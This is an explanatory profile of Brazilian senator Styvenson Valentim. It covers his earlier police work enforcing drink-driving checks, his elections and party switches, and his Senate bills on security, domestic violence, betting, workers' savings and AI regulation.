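# Styvenson Valentim: from traffic police officer in Rio Grande do Norte to senator

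## How did a police officer become well known enough to win a Senate seat?

Eann Styvenson Valentim Mendes, known in politics as Styvenson Valentim, is a Brazilian senator for Rio Grande do Norte, a small state on the north-eastern coast. According to *Rio Grande do Norte elege Styvenson e Samanda de Lula* (2026), a profile from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, he was born in 1977 at the other end of the country, in Rio Branco, capital of the Amazonian state of Acre. He has a law degree and reached the rank of captain in Rio Grande do Norte's military police. He has sat in the Federal Senate since February 2019, and in his first year he filed two of the chamber's early bills on artificial intelligence. Voters re-elected him on 4 October 2026.

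Before 2018 he had never stood for any office. People in the state knew him as the officer who ran the drink-driving checks.

### The dry law and the roadside check

Each Brazilian state has its own military police force (Polícia Militar, PM). Despite the name, its uniformed officers police civilians, patrol streets and roads, and answer to the state governor. On the roads, the force works alongside the Detran, the state traffic department, which licenses drivers and vehicles. Both help enforce Law 11.705 of June 2008 against drink-driving, known as the Lei Seca, or "dry law". Brazilians also use that name for drink-driving checks.

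At a check, officers wave vehicles out of the traffic, ask for the driver's licence and the vehicle's papers, and ask the driver to blow into a breathalyser. Senatran's *18 anos da Lei Seca* (2026), a report by the national traffic secretariat, lists the penalties. The law tolerates no alcohol, though in practice a reading below 0.04 milligrams per litre of exhaled air brings no penalty because of the breathalyser's technical limits. Above that, the driver faces a fine of R$ 2,934.70 (reais), ten times the base amount, and loses the right to drive for 12 months. Refusing the test carries the same fine and suspension. Driving while visibly impaired by alcohol is also a crime, punishable by six months to three years' detention.

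Congress removed the remaining tolerance in 2012 and set the fine at R$ 1,915.38, then raised the fine to its present level in 2016. Valentim had left the checks by August 2016, so drivers probably faced the lower fine in his last years there.

Most drivers who fail the test are not jailed. On one late-December night in Manaus, Amazonas, the local Detran tested 863 drivers in about eight hours, the news site Informe Manaus reported. It caught 56 who had been drinking, its highest count for a single night that year, and nine people went to jail for the criminal offence. Officers also issued 207 fines for all kinds of violations and towed 38 vehicles.

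Between June 2008 and May 2026, Senatran counted 2.45 million fines for refusing the breath test and 1.26 million for driving under the influence. Its analysts suspect that drivers refuse because they don't want to provide evidence for a criminal case. The fines are concentrated at weekends and in the early hours, when people are driving home from parties.

Lei Seca drink-driving checks help explain how a traffic officer could become a public figure. Most police work affects a small part of the population, but a Lei Seca check can stop anyone who owns a car, on a main road, on a night out, and that person can lose the right to drive for a year. This is an inference from how the checks work; nobody has measured how Valentim's own reputation spread.

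### What is known of the police career

Senado Notícias reports that Valentim became known in Rio Grande do Norte as coordinator of the state's Lei Seca checks, but it doesn't say when he joined the police, was promoted or took that post. He has spoken of 16 years in the police. If he was counting up to the start of his Senate term, he joined in about 2003.

The only firm date is 15 August 2016, when the news site G1 reported that he was back in the PM and had become head of an administrative section. Its headline called him the *carrasco* (executioner or hangman) of the Lei Seca. By then he no longer had the roadside job, but his reputation was strong enough for a national news site to identify him by it. It is not clear from the headline why he moved or whether he wanted to.

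No official count of the drivers he stopped, fined or arrested has turned up either. The national register of traffic fines is unlikely to supply one because, according to Senatran, state and municipal bodies did not have to enter their fines there until 2017, the year after he left. The register also credits each fine to the authority with the formal power to issue it, so it may not show the work of military police acting under an agreement. Accident figures cannot settle how much difference he made. *Análise dos impactos da "Lei Seca" e suas alterações em indicadores* (Fontes and Medeiros, 2022) examined road accidents in Rio Grande do Norte in relation to the law and its amendments, but a study of the law cannot isolate one coordinator's contribution.

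Only Valentim's own account of the complaints is available. While defending one of his bills as a senator, he said that he had fallen out with other military police because he had to apply the law to them as well, and that they misunderstood him for not siding with his own corps. The story suits a politician who presents himself as beyond anyone's influence, but it is also plausible, since off-duty officers drive home from parties too. He returned to traffic offences in the Senate, where *Projeto de Lei n° 1612, de 2019* (Valentim, 2019) proposed that repeat offenders undergo a medical and psychological assessment before getting their licences back.

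### The 2018 election

Each Brazilian state has three senators, who serve eight-year terms. The terms are staggered, so a state fills one seat at one general election and two at the next. In 2018, two seats were open. Each voter could vote for two different candidates, and the two with the most votes won, with no second round.

Valentim ran for Rede, a small party associated with the environmentalist Marina Silva, under the ballot name Capitão Styvenson. His best-known opponent was Garibaldi Alves Filho, the sitting senator, who had been mayor of the state capital, governor, federal minister and president of the Senate.

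Valentim, a political novice, led the Senate race from the start. The polling institute IBOPE interviewed 812 voters in the state in August (*Intenção de voto para governador de Rio Grande do Norte/RN*, 2018) and another 812 in September (*Intenção de voto para governador*, 2018), showing them the list of candidates and asking for both of their Senate votes.

| Candidate | 13 August: first vote | 13 August: second vote | 17 September: first vote | 17 September: second vote |
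|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styvenson Valentim | 17.5% | 5.8% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| Zenaide Maia | 7.8% | 3.8% | 16.1% | 9.2% |
| Garibaldi Alves Filho | 13.9% | 6.8% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Geraldo Melo | 8.0% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

First and second votes count equally, so a candidate's support each month is the sum of the two columns. In September, Valentim had the support of about 27% of respondents and Maia about 25%, a gap well within the margin of error for a sample that size. Valentim's lead looks larger in the first-vote column because his supporters tended to name him first. More than three-quarters of his mentions in September were first votes, compared with under half for Melo, a former senator.

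His supporters were also more likely to know his candidate number, which Brazilians type into a machine to vote. Three weeks before polling day, IBOPE asked people whether they knew the number of the candidate they had just named. Of the 167 who gave Valentim their first vote, only 42, or a quarter, correctly answered 180, but the share was lower for Alves Filho (18 of 103) and Maia (17 of 131).

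On 7 October Valentim came first with 745,827 votes, 25.63% of the valid total, according to the state-by-state list in Congresso em Foco's *Senado dá posse ao senador mais jovem da história e outros 53*. Maia won the other seat with 660,315 votes (22.69%), and Alves Filho lost his seat.

Valentim's 25.63% understates his support among voters because it is a share of votes, and each voter could cast two. If everyone used both, a candidate supported by every voter would still get only 50%. Valentim's 745,827 votes imply about 2.91 million valid votes in all (745,827 divided by 0.2563). At two votes each, about 1.455 million people would have voted, and 51% of them would have chosen him. His true share was lower because some people left their second vote blank or spoiled it, so more than 1.455 million took part. Between a quarter and a half of those who cast a valid vote for the Senate chose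 him, probably nearer half.

Leaving out blank, spoiled and undecided answers makes the polls comparable with the election result. On that basis, Valentim had about 24% of all the choices respondents named in August and 21% in September, and his share of the vote in the election was higher than both.

Valentim was one of 54 senators who took the oath on 1 February 2019, and he moved from Rede to Podemos the same year.

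### Did the checkpoints win it?

The timing of IBOPE's first poll is the best evidence that Valentim's Lei Seca post made him well known. IBOPE dated the poll 13 August, and Brazilian law bars candidates from campaigning for votes before 16 August. When interviewers asked people whom they would choose, before showing them a list, 8.7% named Valentim. That was more than for any other candidate, including Alves Filho (6.5%). Valentim had never held office and had not yet begun to campaign, so the recognition must have come from something else, and Senado Notícias credits the Lei Seca post. He was still well known two years after G1 reported that he was working at a desk.

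Valentim can hardly have owed his win to his party, Rede. In a September IBOPE poll, 32% of respondents named the Workers' Party (PT) as the party they liked best. Rede was not among the 15 parties listed separately in the results, and the unlisted parties together drew 3.1%. Marina Silva, Rede's candidate for president, had 4.1% support in the state.

The polls support the claim that he was already famous, and the Senate's profile supports the claim that the checks had made him so. It is reasonable to assume that people voted for him because of the checks, but respondents in neither poll were asked the reason for their choice. In August, 38.3% of respondents named public security as the area where the state had its worst problems, but 43.3% named health, and people can worry about crime without wanting more breathalysers. Voters may have assumed that a strict traffic officer would be strict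 in general, but the polls can't confirm this.

Another explanation is that 2018 was a bad year to be an established politician. In the August poll, 80.8% disapproved of how the governor, Robinson Faria, was running the state, and 92% disapproved of President Michel Temer. When asked to name a Senate candidate without seeing a list, more than a third of respondents said they would leave the vote blank or spoil it. In that mood, a captain with no political past had an advantage over a former president of the Senate, whatever kind of police work he had done. Other states made similar choices. São Paulo elected a candidate who ran as Major Olimpio, Mato Grosso elected one who ran as Juíza ("Judge") Selma, and Sergipe elected Alessandro Vieira, a civil police officer who was also in Rede. The two explanations are compatible, since the checks gave Valentim a name that voters could recall unprompted,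 and the year made it easier for a candidate from outside politics to win.

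## Which parties has he belonged to, and how has he fared at the polls since 2018?

Valentim has changed party three times since he first won his Senate seat. He left Rede for Podemos in 2019, moved to the PSDB (Brazilian Social Democracy Party) on 1 February 2025, and had returned to Podemos by the 2026 election. Between his two Senate campaigns, he ran for governor of Rio Grande do Norte and lost. In 2026 he won a second Senate term with more votes than any previous Senate candidate in the state.

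Brazilian senators often change party. InfoMoney's *Alvo de Lula e Flávio, Senado tem recorde de trocas* (2026) puts the average at 11 switches a year over the last two four-year legislatures, or about one per seat over the whole period. A federal deputy who leaves a party without an accepted reason can lose the seat, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this penalty does not apply to senators.

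### From Rede to Podemos

Rede's statute commits it to legality, respect for diversity and the common good, and decisions by consensus. Five of its candidates won Senate seats in 2018, but the group soon broke up. Alessandro Vieira went to Cidadania, and Valentim went to Podemos, followed later by Flávio Arns, a senator for Paraná.

According to Congresso em Foco, senators moved to Podemos because its leaders were recruiting them in the hope of building the largest group in the chamber. Podemos's leaders also had influence over Muda Senado ("Change the Senate"), a group of senators formed in mid-2019 who promised a new way of doing politics and campaigned against corruption. That cause would have suited an officer with Valentim's reputation for strictness, but no statement by him about the move has turned up, so it is unclear whether this was his reason.

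### The 2022 race for governor

Halfway through his Senate term, Valentim ran for governor as the Podemos candidate against the incumbent, Fátima Bezerra of the PT, the party of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In August 2022 a TCM/TS2 poll put her at 41% and Valentim at 19%.

Bezerra won outright in the first round with about 58% of the valid votes. Valentim came third with about 17%, behind Fábio Dantas.

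That was a poor result for someone who had topped the Senate poll four years earlier, but in 2018 each voter had two Senate votes, so people who preferred another candidate could still vote for Valentim as well. In the governor's race they had only one vote, so he had to be their first choice. He also faced a sitting governor backed by a national party, whereas the incumbents in 2018 had been deeply unpopular. He kept his Senate seat after the defeat, because senators can run for governor without resigning and his term ran until early 2027.

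### The PSDB and the return to Podemos

The PSDB, the party of former president Fernando Henrique Cardoso, was in steep decline by the time Valentim joined. It had elected no senators in 2022 and no state-capital mayors in 2024, and it held 13 of the 513 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. Plínio Valério, of Amazonas, had been its only senator since March 2024.

Valentim and Oriovisto Guimarães, a senator for Paraná who had made his money in education, notified the Senate of their move on the same day. In remarks that Congresso em Foco published, Valério said that both men had understood how much the party needed members of Congress and had come to help it, and he praised Valentim's expertise in public security. Valério gained two colleagues from the move, and his remarks do not explain what Valentim expected to get from a shrinking party less than two years before he was up for re-election.

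One possible attraction of the PSDB was a more prominent place in a smaller group. The 2025 annual report of the Senado Federal shows Podemos with four senators after the two departures, so it had six before them. Valentim was one of three PSDB senators, and on 25 March he became the party's first vice-leader, under Valério. He also joined the Senate's governing board as third substitute secretary. The Senate's gazette of 2 February already listed him as a PSDB member (Senado Federal, 2025).

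Congresso em Foco reported that a group of three senators gave the PSDB the right to a leadership post again, and Valério took it. The benefit probably included the office and staff that come with a recognised leadership, not just the title, since Novo, another small party, had a named leader in 2025 with only one senator. Party leaders speak for their group in the chamber and propose committee members, so the post also affected which committees Valentim sat on that year.

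The move did not fully separate him from his old party. On 18 February, Podemos and the PSDB both joined Democracia, a parliamentary bloc whose parties act together under one leader. Ten weeks later the PSDB's national executive voted unanimously to merge with Podemos, as Congresso em Foco's *Executiva do PSDB aprova fusão com o Podemos* (2025) reported. The executive wanted to stop the party's decline and prepare a presidential campaign from what it called the "democratic centre", away from the extremes. A merger would have reunited Valentim with the senators he had just left, but it had not happened by the end of the year, when the PSDB still had three senators and Podemos had four.

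He was still in the PSDB when the Senate's working year ended on 22 December 2025. The earliest dated report of his return to Podemos is from 2 September 2026, when Senado Notícias' *Styvenson Valentim prevê que fim da escala 6x1 vai beneficiar 15 milhões* (2026) called him a Podemos senator. But he must have rejoined by 4 April, because electoral law requires candidates to belong to their party for at least six months before polling day, which was 4 October. He does not appear to have explained this move in public either.

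He seems to have left the PSDB on good terms. Each Senate candidate runs with two substitutes, who take over the seat in turn if the senator leaves it. In 2026 Valentim's first substitute was Kelly Valentim of Podemos, and his second was Milena Galvão of the PSDB.

Jornal Opção's *Possível adesão do Podemos à federação PRD-SD-Avante pode mexer ainda mais* (2026), published on 6 December, discusses the possibility that his party, Podemos, will join a federation with PRD, Solidariedade and Avante. Parties in a federation keep their names but must act as one in elections and in Congress for at least four years. Podemos would bring nearly 30 federal deputies to the federation.

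### Re-election in 2026

The Senate seats that Valentim and Zenaide Maia won in 2018 were up for election again on 4 October 2026. With 99.8% of polling sections counted, Senado Notícias reported that Valentim had won one seat with 29.2% of the valid votes. Samanda de Lula of the PT, a city councillor in Natal, the state capital, won the other with 17.6%. Valentim's lead over the other winner grew from about three percentage points in 2018 to nearly 12.

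Saulo Vale, a journalist in Mossoró, the state's second city, put Valentim's total at 1,055,000 votes. In *Styvenson diz que não apoiará Allyson nem Cadu*, Vale (2026) called it the highest ever for a Senate candidate in Rio Grande do Norte. The previous record was Garibaldi Alves Filho's 1,042,272 votes in 2010.

Valentim won about 309,000 more votes than in 2018, an increase of 41%. If his 1,055,000 votes were 29.2% of the total, the number of valid votes rose from 2.91 million in 2018 to about 3.61 million. His 2018 share of 25.63% would have given him about 926,000 of those, so roughly 180,000 of his extra votes reflect the larger total and the remaining 129,000 or so reflect a higher share. The number of voters is unlikely to have grown by a quarter in eight years, so fewer people probably left a Senate vote blank or spoiled it.

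Each voter could cast two votes, so at most 58% of those who took part chose Valentim, compared with at most 51% in 2018. Even allowing for people who cast only one, he was clearly more popular as a sitting senator than as a newcomer, and the 2022 defeat had done him no lasting harm.

His new term runs from February 2027 to early 2035.

### Allies on the right

In 2026 Valentim had the backing of Flávio Bolsonaro, the presidential candidate of the right-wing Liberal Party, a senator for Rio de Janeiro and son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. In a livestream on 6 August, Flávio Bolsonaro named Valentim among 47 Senate candidates he would support, as *Flávio Bolsonaro anuncia apoio a 47 candidatos ao Senado* (Maffi, 2026) reported. According to *Quem são os 47 candidatos ao Senado apoiados por Flávio Bolsonaro* (Fantin, 2026), 33 of the 47 belonged to the Liberal Party and 14 to allied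 parties, including Podemos.

Rogério Marinho, the campaign's national coordinator, sat beside Bolsonaro on the livestream. Marinho is also a senator for Rio Grande do Norte, and Vale describes Valentim as one of his main allies there. Marinho said the campaign had chosen alliances that would strengthen its national effort. The endorsement therefore shows that the campaign found Valentim useful and acceptable, but not that he shared its whole programme.

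He returned the support after his own re-election. On 8 October, before the run-offs for president and governor, he told Vale, a presenter on a Mossoró radio station, that he would work for Bolsonaro's election. That morning, Sabóia (2026) wrote in *Flávio deve receber apoio do Podemos após adesão do Republicanos* that the senator's party, Podemos, was about to endorse Bolsonaro too.

He refused to take a side in the race for governor between Cadu de Lula of the PT and Allyson Bezerra of União Brasil, a large party to the right of the PT. "To me, Cadu and Allyson are the same," he said. If his only aim had been to keep the PT out of the governor's office, he would have had reason to back Bezerra.

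His alignment in the Senate has been similarly loose. Congresso em Foco described him in 2025 as having an opposition profile, along with Valério and Guimarães. But he held no post on either side that year, while the state's other two senators did. Marinho was leader of the Opposition, and Maia was one of the government's vice-leaders. In September 2026, a month before the election, Valentim predicted in a speech that 15 million workers would benefit from a constitutional amendment, first proposed by a PT deputy, to replace the six-day working week with a five-day one.

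Valentim therefore opposes the PT in elections and supports the Bolsonaro family's candidate for president, but is willing to praise a measure that came from the PT. Calling him a *bolsonarista* would go further than his own statements. In the October interview, he justified one of his choices by what it would bring to his state.

### The contest for the Senate presidency

That choice was about who should be president of the Senate from February 2027. The president of the Senate also presides over Congress as a whole and has a large say in which bills come to a vote. Davi Alcolumbre of União Brasil, the current president, wants another term, and Marinho is challenging him. Valentim is an ally of both men.

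On 8 October Valentim declared his support for Marinho. He said that Rio Grande do Norte could have a "second chance" to provide a president of Congress, and that he would put his state first. He presumably counted Alves Filho, who had held the post before, as the first. His argument was about the state's influence in Brasília, and he did not criticize Alcolumbre.

Four weeks later, on 4 November, he missed the launch of Marinho's candidacy. Vale (2026), in *Styvenson ausente do lançamento da candidatura de Rogério Marinho*, reported that 33 senators attended and that Valentim's absence puzzled Bolsonaro's supporters. Vale pointed to Valentim's strong ties with Alcolumbre but gave no explanation from him. Missing one event is weak evidence that he changed his mind, and he has not publicly withdrawn his support.

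His vote matters because the contest is close. A candidate needs 41 of the 81 votes, and the ballot is secret. According to *A projeção otimista dos aliados de Marinho para conquistar a presidência* (Mazzoco, 2026), the secrecy worries Marinho's side because senators can break their promises unseen. Marinho responded by asking senators on the right to disclose their votes. He wanted to prevent hidden support for Alcolumbre, according to *Rogério Marinho defende voto aberto na disputa contra Alcolumbre* (Fantin, 2026).

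By late November, Alcolumbre's allies were counting on 43 votes and Marinho was claiming 44, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *O cálculo de aliados para manter Alcolumbre na Presidência do Senado* (2026). Those figures add up to 87, six more than there are senators. If both counts were sincere, at least six senators had led both sides to expect their vote. Valentim's ties to both candidates raise the question of whether he was one of them, but neither camp's list of names is public.

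On 3 December, when the two sides were still bargaining over seats on the governing board, *O placar da disputa pelo Senado nas contas de Davi Alcolumbre* (Rahal, 2026) reported possible defections within Marinho's own party. Valentim's last known statement on the subject is his interview of 8 October. Nobody will be able to check whether he kept to it unless he shows his ballot in February.

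## What has he worked on in the Senate?

Valentim has worked mainly on public security in the Senate, according to Senado Notícias. He has also worked on artificial intelligence, betting, workers' savings and working hours. Nobody appears to have published a count of everything he has filed since 2019, which would be needed to rank these subjects by number of bills.

The Senate has approved at least three of his bills, but none seems to have become law yet. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, changed one and sent it back to the Senate. There is no record of a Chamber vote on the other two.

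### Committees and the governing board

Much of a senator's influence over legislation comes through committees. A committee's president gives each bill to a rapporteur, who studies it and recommends approval, change or rejection before the members vote. On many bills, that vote is the Senate's final decision. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1713, de 2022* (2022), the official record of one of Valentim's bills, shows an example. After the committee approved the bill, senators had five working days to appeal, and the full Senate would have voted only if a tenth of them (nine of 81) had asked. No senator did, so the bill did not go to a full Senate vote.

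Valentim was once vice-president of the Social Affairs Committee (CAS), which deals with health, welfare and labour. Senado Notícias does not give dates for the post, but Senado Federal's *Comissão de Assuntos Sociais* shows that the committee elected its current president and vice-president on 19 February 2025, so he must have left by then. He has been a substitute member since 7 April 2025 and votes only when a full member is absent.

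He has been a full member of the Public Security Committee (CSP) since 19 February 2025, when the PSDB, his party at the time, nominated him. Senado Federal's *Comissão de Segurança Pública* lists 19 full seats. Flávio Bolsonaro chairs the committee, and Rogério Marinho is also a member.

The CSP examines bills on crime and policing. In June 2026 it approved up to ten years' confinement for adolescents who commit violent offences, as Senado Notícias' *Adolescentes em conflito com a lei poderão ser internados por 10 anos* (2026) reported. A month later it backed tougher treatment of crimes that two or more people commit with the help of someone under 18, according to Senado Notícias' *CSP aprova agravante para crime cometido com participação de menor* (2026). That bill then went to the Constitution and Justice Committee (CCJ) for the deciding vote, as criminal bills often do. Valentim's seat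 on the CSP therefore gives him early influence over such bills, though the committee often doesn't make the final decision.

On 1 February 2025 Valentim became the third of four substitutes on the Senate's governing board, who stand in for absent secretaries. The board has seven full members: the president, two vice-presidents and four secretaries. According to Congresso em Foco, the third and fourth secretaries call the roll, count votes when someone asks for a check, and help the president with the count in elections. The post brings Valentim close to the people who run the Senate but gives him little power of his own.

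### Repeat drink-drivers

Valentim filed PL 1612/2019 on 20 March 2019, less than seven weeks after taking his seat. Of his bills, it draws most clearly on his police work. At the checks he used to run, a driver who fails the breath test faces the same fine and suspension whether they drink every day or drank too much on one occasion. The bill would require the authorities to find out whether at least some repeat offenders drink habitually.

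A driver caught for a second time within a year would need a medical and psychological assessment by professionals accredited by the state's Detran before getting the licence back. If they recommended treatment or a course on alcohol and drugs, the traffic authority could make it compulsory. For drivers convicted of the criminal offence, the bill would add the course to the existing penalties and require the judge to have the state offer free treatment, preferably without a hospital stay.

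In his written case for the bill, Valentim treated drink-driving as a health problem. He cited an estimate that alcohol plays a part in one in five road accidents caused by men in Brazil, and one in twenty caused by women. He also argued that treatment would help families, because alcohol is often present in domestic violence. He wrote that promoting health was the cheapest and most effective way to reduce the number of road victims, but he gave no evidence that compulsory assessments stop people from reoffending.

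He did not mention his own years at the checks either, so the link to his police career is an inference, though an easy one.

The bill would probably affect few drivers. A first offence already brings a 12-month suspension, so drivers caught again within a year would often be driving while suspended or still waiting for their first case to finish. Someone caught every two years would never face the assessment. Valentim also wrote that people convicted of the criminal offence would need the assessment, but the clause on that offence requires only the course.

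The two senators who have reported on Valentim's bill, Fabiano Contarato in February 2020 and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo in August 2025, both recommended approving it with one amendment. The CCJ, which could pass the bill without a vote of the full Senate, put it on the agenda for 27 August 2025, but there is no record that it voted. Since neither rapporteur opposed the bill, the delay of more than seven years is probably due more to low priority than to resistance.

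### Organised crime and the attacks of March 2023

PL 3283/2021 would extend Brazil's Anti-Terrorism Law of 2016 to criminal gangs. According to Vieira, the bill's first rapporteur in the CSP, the original text would treat certain acts as terrorism if people committed them, "for any reason", in the name or interest of a terrorist organisation or an organised criminal group. One such act is obstructing the free movement of people, goods and services.

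The words "for any reason" matter because the 2016 law defines terrorism partly by motive, such as xenophobia or religious prejudice. A gang that burns buses to pressure a state government has no such motive. The regional news site Itabira Online reported that the bill covers militias and drug factions and is meant to punish their members more heavily than criminals who act alone.

In the early hours of 14 March 2023, criminals in Valentim's state, Rio Grande do Norte, shot at police bases and set fire to public buildings and buses. The same day, Valentim (2023), in *Ofício nº 47/2023*, asked the justice minister, Flávio Dino, to consider sending in federal forces. He cited press reports of attacks in at least ten cities and reproduced a message in which a gang, the Sindicato do Crime, complained of conditions in the state's prisons and told its members to attack public bodies.

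In the letter, Valentim also accused the state government of leaving millions in security funds unspent and of failing to stop the violence despite knowing of the plan. The governor was Fátima Bezerra, who had beaten him in an election five months earlier. A senator cannot order federal forces into a state, and it is not known whether the letter influenced Dino.

The attacks may have helped his terrorism bill advance. It had been waiting in the CSP since December 2021, and it got a rapporteur on 16 March 2023, two days after the attacks began. The committee approved it on 28 March. But a new legislature had just started, and committees were assigning rapporteurs to many old bills, including Valentim's bill on domestic violence, which got its first rapporteur that month.

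The CCJ approved the terrorism bill in May 2023, no one appealed, and the Senate sent it to the Chamber on 13 June, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3283, de 2021* (2021).

The human rights group Conectas had opposed the bill. In its *Nota pública sobre os riscos da aprovação do Projeto de Lei 3283/2021* (2023), it objected that the bill put "civil disturbances" on a par with terrorism and brought back ideas that had failed in 2016. It placed the bill among efforts in Congress to target social movements. Ordinary protesters would have some protection, because the bill applies only to acts on behalf of a criminal or terrorist group, but they would have less if prosecutors described a protest movement as a criminal organisation. The CCJ amended the text after Conectas published its note in April, so the objection may not fully apply to the version now in the Chamber. Opposition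 continued in March 2024, when the city council of São José dos Campos, in São Paulo state, sent the Senate a motion condemning the bill.

Two of Valentim's other security proposals have also been delayed. One of them, PL 5550/2020, would increase the penalties for theft, robbery and receiving stolen goods. Senate minutes show that a committee took it off the agenda even though the rapporteur, Hamilton Mourão, supported it.

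The other would create a Senate prize for people who find ways to improve public security or take part in police action of national importance. It needs no vote in the Chamber, and two Senate committees approved it in 2023. Since 5 June of that year it has been waiting for a rapporteur on the governing board, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Resolução do Senado n° 94, de 2019* (2019). Valentim was elected a substitute member of the same board, but this has apparently not moved the proposal forward.

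### Domestic violence

Brazilian prosecutors can pursue some crimes only if the victim files a formal complaint, normally within six months of learning who the offender is. Alexandra Ferreira Gregorio, a lawyer and psychologist, argues that this limit, which dates from 1941, is too short for domestic violence. The abuse often lasts longer than six months, and many women first speak about it long after the deadline, on social media.

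In *Projeto de Lei nº 1.713, de 2022*, Valentim (2022) proposed a longer time limit in cases of domestic violence against women. In October 2023, the CCJ approved a version that also gave cases of violence against women priority in the courts. A year later, the Chamber replaced the text with one that sets the limit at 12 months and leaves out the court priority (Câmara dos Deputados, 2024).

Of the three bills the Senate has approved, this one is closest to becoming law. Both houses have accepted a longer limit, and the Senate now has to choose between the Chamber's text and its own before the bill goes to the president. But the last step listed in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1713, de 2022 (Substitutivo da Câmara dos Deputados)* (2024) is from 30 October 2024, when the bill went back to the CCJ to wait for a rapporteur.

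This bill would give victims more time to decide whether to go to the police. Unlike the bills on terrorism and theft, it would not lengthen anyone's sentence.

### Betting advertisements

Valentim's bill PL 2985/2023 would have banned advertising for online betting companies in any medium, according to Carlos Portinho of the Liberal Party, the rapporteur in the Senate's sports committee.

The Senate passed a milder substitute text, written by Portinho, that allows advertising with restrictions. It would generally keep athletes, artists, influencers and public authorities out of advertisements, as SoloAzar's *Brazilian Senate approves key restrictions on bets* (2025) reported. Advertisements could show live odds, which change during a match and can encourage impulsive bets, only on the betting company's own site or app. Vixio's *How Brazil’s New Gambling Advertising Restrictions Will Impact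 Operators* notes that some of the other requirements already existed in government rules or the advertising industry's own code.

In October 2026, Senado Notícias still described the bill as a ban on betting advertisements. Valentim's original bill was a ban, which was his central demand, but the Senate approved a version without one.

Portinho took almost 18 months to deliver his first report on the bill. On a single day, 28 May 2025, the sports committee approved his substitute, party leaders from both government and opposition requested urgent consideration, and the full Senate passed it. It reached the Chamber on 11 June, the last step recorded in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2985, de 2023* (2023).

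Parts of Valentim's bill could become redundant if either of two other measures becomes law. In September 2026 another Senate committee approved a separate bill with wider limits on betting advertisements and sponsorship, according to Senado Notícias' *CCT aprova restrições à publicidade e ao patrocínio de bets* (2026). President Lula has issued a provisional measure on betting, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Juliboni (2026), in *Proibição das bets*, reported in October that deputies wanted to change the decree, with tougher rules but no ban on betting sites.

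### Workers' savings and working hours

Valentim's bill PL 1540/2019 would let workers withdraw money from the FGTS for essential surgery and university courses. Employers in Brazil pay into this fund for each employee, and it is meant to protect workers who lose their jobs. Workers can withdraw the money only for reasons listed in law. In 2019 there were 20, including buying a home, retirement and serious illness, according to the local news site JOLRN.

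He argued in a speech that the money already belonged to the workers, and that 900,000 Brazilians were waiting for non-urgent operations. Paulo Paim, a PT senator, agreed and pointed out that workers would no longer have to arrange their own dismissal to withdraw their savings. The drawback is that workers who spend the money on a degree won't have it if they lose their jobs, but none of the senators JOLRN quoted raised this.

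The magazine Veja had suggested that private universities were lobbying for the bill. They would gain if students could pay fees from the fund. Valentim replied that he had proposed it without any outside influence. It is unclear what happened to the bill after that.

He returned to labour issues in September 2026 with a speech supporting a five-day working week. The CCJ had approved the constitutional amendment, PEC 221/2019, that day, which he called historic. He rejected warnings that the change would cause inflation and unemployment, but the argument quoted by Senado Notícias is about health. He said that overwork leads the country to lose workers to illness, stress or depression. He also complained that the debate had become a contest between left and right, and said it was impossible to discuss anything in the Senate while that continued.

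## Where does artificial intelligence fit among his priorities?

Artificial intelligence looks like a minor subject in Valentim's Senate work, and most of what he is known to have done on it dates from his first year. He filed two bills on AI in 2019 and later tried to add his main idea to another senator's bill. He also sat on the CTIA, the temporary committee that examined the Senate's AI bills together. In December 2024 the Senate passed a much longer bill by another senator and archived both of his.

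### The two bills of 2019

Valentim proposed PL 5051/2019 on 16 September 2019, according to *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 5051, of 2019* (2019), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020), in *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, called it Brazil's first bill to regulate AI.

*Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019* (Valentim, 2019) has only seven articles. It is based on the idea that AI exists to serve people and improve human well-being. Its principles include human dignity, privacy, transparency and human supervision, and its aim is to reconcile economic development with the value of human work.

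Article 4 has the most practical consequences. Under it, decision-making systems based on AI "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making". The kind of human supervision required depends on how serious the decision is. If the system causes damage, its supervisor is liable.

The bill also sets guidelines for federal, state and local governments, which should educate people to live and work with AI, protect and train workers, ensure that AI is adopted gradually, and regulate its uses proactively.

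PL 5691/2019 would create a national policy to encourage the development of AI. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), a committee agenda, reprints the bill, which calls for investment in research, training for specialists, tax incentives for companies that innovate, and a "just digital transition" that limits the harm to workers. AI systems would have to be intelligible and make traceable decisions without discriminatory bias. The bill mentions science funds and partnerships as ways to carry out the policy, but sets no budget or targets and puts no agency in charge.

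The second bill would also require less human control. Systems would have to let people intervene "whenever necessary", whereas PL 5051 would leave every decision to a person.

Sources disagree on when he filed the second bill, PL 5691. Peixoto and Coutinho, in *Inteligência Artificial e Regulação*, give 16 September 2019 for both bills, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019) shows that the Senate read PL 5691 on 25 October, and both Parentoni and colleagues and the law firm BMA date it to October.

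### The reasons he gave

In his written case for PL 5051, Valentim said that AI could bring large gains in productivity and quality but also carried risks, so Brazil should not adopt it without minimum rules. He said he did not want to hold the technology back. He argued that human supervision would prevent a system's mistakes from having unwanted consequences, that the liability clause would remove doubt about who was responsible, and that training and protection for workers would reduce the technology's negative effects. He cited no case of harm and did not explain why existing law on damages was inadequate.

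He argued for PL 5691 mainly on economic grounds. He cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise productivity by up to 40%, but he did not say which countries it covered. He also wrote that other nations already had AI strategies and that Brazil could not go without one.

### Who answers for a wrongly refused loan?

Suppose a bank's software wrongly rates a shopkeeper as a bad risk. The bank refuses a loan, so the shopkeeper loses the lease on a new shop.

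Under PL 5051 the software could only advise, so someone at the bank would have to make the decision. Because a refusal can do serious harm, that person would presumably have to do more than click "confirm". If the refusal was still wrong, the shopkeeper could claim damages from the system's "supervisor". The bill does not define that word, which could mean the employee who handled the application, the manager in charge of the software, the bank itself or the company that built the system.

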